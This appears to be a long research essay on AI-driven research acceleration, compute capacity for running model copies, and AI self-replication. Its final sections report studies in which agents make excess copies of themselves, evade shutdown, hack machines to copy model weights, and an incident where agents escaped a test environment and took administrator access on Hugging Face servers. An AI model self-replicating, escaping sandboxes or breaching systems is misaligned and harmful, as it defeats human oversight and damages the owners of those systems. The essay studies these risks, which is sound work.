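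Anthropic's staff had been reporting much larger gains for months. Users of Mythos Preview estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work per hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely and says that anyone who believed it should expect powerful AI much sooner. By October, staff in informal polls were reporting a 12-fold gain, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

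A survey by METR (2026) shows another problem with self-reports. Respondents said AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some tasks take so little effort with AI that people do more of them, including ones that weren't worth doing before.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about quality seems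 the weakest, since an AI can very easily write long code.

Anthropic's official statements were more cautious than those of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed the speed had not yet doubled. According to Benzinga (2026), the company lowered its confidence in that view because models had begun to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

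The August statement and METR's November finding use different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the company's earlier pace to get its figure of 1.9. An AI contribution of about 1.6, as calculated above, is consistent with both. Most outsiders had expected a much smaller contribution.

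### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The doubling is relative to Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which METR acknowledged might have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can adopt methods that already work elsewhere, so it improves quickly until it catches up. If this were the main cause, adding Anthropic's newest models should have lowered the estimate. It rose from 1.7 to 1.9 instead, which is some evidence that catching up isn't the whole explanation.

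The industry-wide speed-up that came with reasoning models can't by itself explain a further doubling from late 2025. Epoch AI dates that speed-up to April 2024, when the best score on its index began growing 90% faster. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the speed-up.

Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller speedup. The company's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The 17% difference is rough because the figures cover different models and periods, but it suggests that Anthropic's doubled pace may not extend to every frontier developer.

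Spending is another possible explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster rise in training compute, because Anthropic could have spent more on experiments, data or staff. METR saw figures on several of these inputs, but the public can't see how it weighed them.

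The index may also overstate progress, because it covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and much valuable work cannot be graded that way. But METR said it might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Capability indices measure finished models. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published an earlier measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Given some text that it hasn't seen, a base model (the product of pretraining) assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The loss is the average, over all N tokens of a test text, of

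loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

The choice of test text matters because a model can recite passages from its training data. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff as saying that they know this code isn't publicly available and that it is still the best test text they have found.

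GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then stayed almost flat for nearly three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, one after another.

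METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The published points are consistent with a similar ratio, since the loss fell by about 0.09 in just under four years (roughly 0.024 a year) and then by about 0.14 in ten months (roughly 0.17 a year).

More of the same would not have produced this. The usual scaling law for loss is

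loss = E + A ÷ C^α

where C is effective compute, A and α are constants, and E is a floor set by whatever in the text is truly unpredictable. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the gap between the loss and the floor. The gap keeps shrinking, so under steady growth in effective compute the loss should fall more slowly each year. OpenAI's fell faster.

Nobody knows the floor, E, so it is hard to judge how impressive the recent fall in loss is. The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have closed 35% of the remaining gap if E were 0.5, and 70% if E were 0.7. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as the loss nears the floor, even though each small drop in loss will then correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

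The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was close to zero, in years when OpenAI's models improved enormously by other means. It therefore does not mean that the models are improving seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part of it to automation, though Pachocki adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that interviews with the company's researchers are consistent with this. The pretraining team credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the team said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with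 key insights, and another had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

By this account, AI began to supply important ideas only near the end of the period of rapid improvement, too late to have caused most of it. But the interviews leave out more ordinary help. If an agent writes the code for an experiment and monitors it overnight, a human idea may reach the final model months sooner, and the human still gets the credit. OpenAI's estimate that automation played a smaller part seems reasonable, but counting who had the ideas would understate automation's contribution.

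Years of human research could well show up in the loss all at once. A developer can test many improvements at small scale and wait for a large new computing cluster before combining them in one big training run. The loss would stay flat while the work accumulated and drop when the run finished. If that happened, the 2026 rate includes progress from earlier years, and the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the 2026 rate and in about 17 months at the long-run average.

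Compute is a more plausible cause at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled during 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but nobody has done so for OpenAI.

Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token, an equally good model will show a loss about 10% higher, because it has to predict more at every step. At a loss of 0.9, that is a difference of 0.09, as much as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The switch could therefore have hidden progress and made the curve look too flat in the earlier years. It would not explain the steep fall from GPT-5.3 onwards unless OpenAI changed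 tokenizers again.

The test text is also fairly small, as OpenAI admits, though Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Because a second company reached a similar score, OpenAI's low losses are less likely to come from a peculiarity of its own training data.

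Accumulated research combined with more compute seems the most likely of these explanations for most of the fall. It also provides the least evidence about takeoff, because a feedback loop requires AI to cause the improvement. Pachocki thinks AI could start to do this soon. He draws a comparison with mathematics, where OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year before one model suddenly began to solve them. He can imagine a similarly sudden series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and chips however good the ideas are.

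### How agents perform on real research work

Naam objects that forecasters have relied on benchmarks and should look at how AI performs in actual jobs. His main evidence comes from OpenAI, which measures how often its agents (models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor) succeed at tasks its researchers give them. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

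Naam estimates from these data that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, a figure he raised to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The estimate from Google's data is about 9 minutes. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can also be converted into task lengths, using a rule of thumb that the length doubles with every five points. This gives estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because its task times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist is often much quicker. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends.

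The 80% standard has a large effect on this result. The table below gives OpenAI's published success rates for two groups of tasks, treated here as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours. It also gives the task lengths at which an S-shaped (logistic) curve through each month's two rates would reach 50% and 80% success.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
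| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points can't fix a curve precisely, and the 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data. Even so, the task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, the kind of growth benchmark forecasts assume, while the length at 80% success hardly changed. Agents apparently got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

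OpenAI warns that part of the rise in the success rate may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have started delegating harder work, which would lower the rate and hide improvement.

Naam makes a strong case against converting an index score into a number of hours that AI can work alone. A forecast that uses this conversion to date the automation of research needs a much wider margin of error. His evidence also gives some reason to discount METR's doubling, since Anthropic's index consists of gradeable tasks, the kind on which benchmark results have diverged from results in daily work.

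But METR's finding compares the growth of Anthropic's scores with their earlier growth, so it does not depend on task lengths. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. And unreliable agents can speed up research considerably if a person can quickly tell good results from bad. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. The average researcher's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, up from about half a day in May.

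People remained heavily involved in that work. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

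OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they meant that a team of 60 with agents matches a team of 100 without, agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade. It is far below the multiplier of 12 in Anthropic's staff polls. The effect on OpenAI's pace of progress should be smaller still, because extra labour doesn't bring extra compute for experiments.

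### Loss limits and embedded evaluators

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve because he wants developers to use such measurements to slow down together. He proposes that they agree not to cross a first limit, defined by loss and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. Loss is appealing because it tracks the strength of base models whether people or AI produced the improvement.

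He lists several weaknesses himself. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would at least remove the effect of different tokenizers. Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, which is a harder problem.

Kaplan made that problem the centre of his reply in December, when he published the loss curve for successive Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, IT之家 reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. He found the same pattern in OpenAI's models:

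| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also expects that developers under such a limit would find ways to game the measure, or would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the rewards are badly designed, the model can learn to raise its score instead of doing what people wanted.

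OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute would move elsewhere. After the company placed security restrictions on its Astra model, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

Kaplan's objection is a convincing reason not to use loss as the only limit, but a much weaker reason not to publish it. The loss curve would have misled anyone who used it to measure overall progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but in 2026 it showed a change that was only faintly visible in OpenAI's capability index.

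Kaplan wants to combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators, separately from METR's assessment. McCandlish argues that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

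METR's assessment supports his point about access. Its staff could compare test scores with compute records and question the people who had done the work, which outsiders can't do with published numbers alone. An evaluator who stayed would also keep up better with new models, since Anthropic probably finished training two more during the eleven weeks METR spent there. But nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the evidence behind the 80% figure, whereas once OpenAI had released its curve, Ord and others could look for flaws in it and Microsoft could test its own model against it. Embedded evaluators wouldn't change this if the company could still decide what they publish.

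## How many copies of a model could existing computers run?

The agents that already do research at OpenAI and Anthropic are copies of finished models, and a developer can run as many copies as its chips can support. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. When training ends, the same chips can run the finished model with much less computation per token, so the developer can run many copies without buying new hardware.

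### From a training run to a number of copies

Each of a model's weights, also called parameters, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. Running a model therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.) Training starts with the same step, then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward step costs about 4 more operations, which brings training to about 6:

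training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

If the training cluster is as efficient at generating tokens as it was at training the model, then in the time training took, it can generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's number of parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster could then generate

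3 × 15 trillion ÷ 7.8 million ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, that is about 116,000 copies. If people think at around 380 words a minute, each copy would produce text about six times as fast as a person thinks, and could run day and night.

### How wide the range becomes

The figure of 116,000 depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it, when they are usually less efficient. Training typically reaches about 35% of peak speed, while Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes 5% to 30% for inference.

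The number of copies that existing chips could run depends heavily on how much text each copy is processing, mainly because of memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies at once. But the chip must also read a separate record of the text each copy has processed so far, and that record grows with the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. With requests of 8,000 tokens, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second, enough for 400 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. With requests of 128,000 tokens, more like those of an agent in the middle of a long coding job, they could generate only 500 million tokens per second, enough for 10 million copies at the same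 speed.

Model size also affects the number of copies, although it cancels out of the simple ratio. With a fixed training budget, a developer that triples the number of parameters can train on only a third as many tokens, and the cluster can run only a third as many copies.

The amount of work each copy can do also depends on how many tokens it uses to reason. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour. A copy generating 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million a day, enough to do what between half a person and five people would do in an eight-hour day.

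| Change to the example | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run the model at 5% or 30% of peak, after training at 35% | 17,000 copies | 99,000 copies |
| Three times or one third the parameters, same training compute | 39,000 copies | 347,000 copies |
| 1 million or 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 62,500 workers | 625,000 workers |
| All three together | 3,000 workers | 1.6 million workers |

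Hardware tests suggest that the example overestimates how many copies older chips could run. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, the training cluster would have about 3,300 H100s, and each chip would have to run 35 of the 116,000 copies. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a more realistic test, in which simulated agents work continuously through real coding sessions of varying length. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, sustained only 1.4 agents per chip, while the newer GB300 sustained 57.5. The tested model may have been larger than the one in the example, but at 1.4 agents per chip the cluster would run fewer than 5,000 copies.

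Epoch AI estimated in the GPT-5 period that OpenAI as a whole could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI's models were generating roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the number of tokens a person thinks in a day gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the number GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute, gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI stresses that these workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees.

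The number of copies would matter a lot in the first months after human-level AI arrives. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the likely size of the first AI population, argues that the world would at first be virtually unchanged if such AI is expensive to run, but that hundreds of millions of cheap copies would transform it suddenly.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of installed chips that a new model could use at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued in 2008 that an AI might improve abruptly by gaining access to existing computing power. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the idea in 2010 by considering a world in which hardware became good enough for human-level AI long before anybody wrote the software. Chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so huge numbers of copies of the first such AI could run from the start.

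Part of that happened with language models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

Few of those chips are idle now. The overhang today consists mainly of chips that are serving customers and that a developer could move to research. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, so moving all of it would roughly double what the company had for research. The switch would be quick because these chips already run copies of the company's models and would only need different work. A developer could also move some computing power to research without turning customers away. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered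 usage limits at busy hours and encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times, which suggests that some of its chips have spare capacity for part of the day.

Counting chips in H100e understates how fast the capacity to run AI agents is growing. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Li applied this index to all AI chips sold to date in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and estimated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents that each H100e could support therefore rose by about 77%. The 4.6-fold estimate covers the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian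 news report. The estimate assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and adds about 1,000 more per request.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, account for most of the difference. They made up half of the world's peak compute by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents. In Li's model, one GB300 does as much agent work as eight H200s.

The growth rate of 4.6 could be too high or too low. When Epoch AI checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected, but if only new chips do, it is too high. The test by Artificial Analysis suggests the rate is too low, because a GB300 sustained about 41 times as many agents as an H200 in that test.

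Growth in total agent capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will fall towards 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's next chip to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2, whereas the GB300 improved on the H200 by a factor of eight.

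Even so, two years' output of chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, according to Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They based their calculation on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion agents with cheap models. Delays in building data centres could postpone some of this capacity.

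### The case that copies would transform research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the number of AIs doing research could grow far faster than any human workforce has. It estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, while the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold. At those rates, AI companies could run 25 times as many copies each year, even if the copies got no smarter. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If there were 100,000 AIs doing research at the start, close to the number in the example above, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

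The factor of 25 probably counts some progress twice, because the 10-fold figure comes from prices, which also fall when chips improve. But the 2.5 looks low for agents after the past year. Developers could also use the gains for smarter models instead of more copies, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would often be more valuable.

To turn research effort into progress, they use a standard model from economics:

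rate of progress = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 32 times as fast. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows 5-fold a year for a decade after it matches human effort. Even with both effects included, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in those ten years.

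### Duplicated work, experiments and customers

The value of λ is based on human researchers, and copies might do better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent penalty for adding researchers arises because a growing profession recruits less able people. Copies of one model would not have this problem, but they would start with the same knowledge and habits, so they might try the same ideas more often than people do.

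The shape of the curve matters even more. In a footnote based on a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S^λ with a logarithm chosen to give the same return to extra researchers today. This models a world where the work that is easy to divide among researchers runs out, and progress has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Multiplying research effort by ten million then makes progress about 13 times as fast. Under the original formula, it would be nearly 180,000 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that with the logarithm, their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. Current data can't be used to tell which curve is right, because the two agree at today's level of effort and differ only far beyond it.

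The need for compute to run experiments is an obvious reason to take the flatter curve seriously. OpenAI had perhaps 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. Shared among 7 million digital workers, that would give each one about three hours a day on a single H100. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that with so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment very carefully and get more from old data and simulations. This would help, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's researchers seem to find compute harder to give up than colleagues. When OpenAI surveyed them on what they would give up to keep coding agents, the median answer was 30% for compute and 40% for headcount.

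Copies that work together also have to coordinate. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports an experiment by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent saw only part of a national flag and the group had to agree on which country it belonged to. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Research doesn't usually require everyone to agree, so a laboratory could usefully run far more than 16 agents. But a person or another agent has to decide which of their conflicting results to trust.

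Paying customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold. It was very unsure about the demand figure, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. If the estimate is roughly right, tokens from large models will become more expensive, and every chip that a developer moves to research will cost it more in lost sales. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next data centre might therefore move fewer chips than it could, although one that believed it was close to fully automated research might accept the loss.

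OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of how these limits combine. The value of coding-agent use by its researchers has lately been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users at least $23,000. No published measure of the company's progress has grown nearly as fast. This is only weak evidence about the effect of extra copies, because some of the work may not have produced results yet and part of the increase could come from longer reasoning or more expensive models.

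### The case that large groups add less than expected

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that many agents working in parallel can solve problems faster, but he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He finds that on harder problems, the gains in multi-agent experiments often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, far below the level assumed in models of an intelligence explosion.

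A chess game that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention fits his argument. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that greater ability can be worth a vast number of extra people, but it also shows how little the extra people added.

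Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and he extrapolates far beyond it, from about a hundred agents to a billion. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is prominent evidence against his view, since it is widely credited to a large swarm of agents. But in mathematics an agent can often check a proof without running an experiment, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds, whereas an idea for training a better model usually has to be tested on scarce chips.

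Copies could still play a large part in takeoff under Naam's distinction. Much of the work of building a model, such as writing code, preparing data and monitoring training runs, is easy to divide among agents, and doing it faster would shorten the time between models. If Naam is right about hard problems, the speed-up from adding copies would level off once that work was no longer the slowest part, and further acceleration would have to come from better models.

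## Could a model spread by copying itself, and how quickly?

A developer that runs copies of a model on its own chips knows roughly how many there are and can switch them off. If it publishes the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, other people can run copies too. They don't have to report how many they run, and the developer can't take the weights back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that open models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in late 2025.

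A model self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, which would add copies that no person had decided to run. To do this, it needs its own weights, which it normally can't read because they are stored on a different machine from the one where it uses tools. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the file holding its weights could make an exact copy of it, as with any other file.

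The copy then needs suitable chips. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Two smaller Qwen models each ran on a single A100, an older chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, and should also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. A model has to pay for such a machine or break into somebody else's. The new copy has to make another before the machine's owner removes it.

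### Tests of self-replication

Early tests covered only parts of this process. In RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing resources or setting up a model on a new machine. The researchers scored these tasks separately and did not test whether the model could do them all in sequence. In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested copying from start to finish. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 70% of trials, but they had given it access to the target machine.

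*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. Each of the 21 agents ran a service on a group of servers. In one task, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the agent had a tool that could start more copies of its service. More than half of the agents showed a marked tendency to make too many. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both started new copies in all ten of their trials, but Qwen made more than it needed every time and Claude never did.

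Explicit prohibitions reduced copying in some models. When the instructions forbade using more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying entirely, and OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, and Qwen3-32B did so in 90%.

Copying was easy in this test because the agents already had permission to use the cluster and could start a new copy from stored software with a single command. For closed models such as Claude, the new copies were presumably just the agent software, which still sent its requests to the developer's servers. The test therefore provides more evidence about whether agents refrain from copying themselves than about whether they are able to spread.

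In a February 2026 report, Liu and colleagues used a similar cluster to test whether agents could survive removal. All four people who wrote the September study also worked on this one, so the two aren't independent. The agent was told to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Adding copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't touch. Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new copy in some trial, but 14 never managed to move to a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of its trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest count of excess copies but succeeded in only 20% of its trials, so making many copies and keeping one alive appear to be different skills.

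The study by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade came closest to testing the whole process. In May 2026 they reported tests in which a model had to break into a second machine, copy a set of weights to it and get the copy to answer requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but Claude and GPT models can't access theirs, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

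| Model | Weights copied | Took full control of the machine | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 81% | 13% |
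| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs. The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B also succeeded in 33% of runs, but that was 16 of 48, which is consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 47%.

The Claude models struggled with the steps after breaking in. Opus 4 took over the target every time but usually failed to move the weights or start the model. Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months mainly by getting better at this fairly ordinary engineering work, which developers are training them to do anyway.

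Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy setting up the next. They stopped the chain there, with the last copy still working. One demonstration isn't enough to estimate a success rate. In a larger set of laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

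The models had a lot of help. The researchers told them to replicate, named the target and made sure it had the right chips. Each target also had a deliberate weakness and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He knew of no case of self-replication outside a laboratory, and thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers of model files are routine in places that run AI. Those places also have suitable chips, so O'Reilly's point about conspicuous transfers probably applies best to networks where a copy couldn't run anyway.

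### The 2026 incidents

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into well-defended machines that nobody had prepared for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

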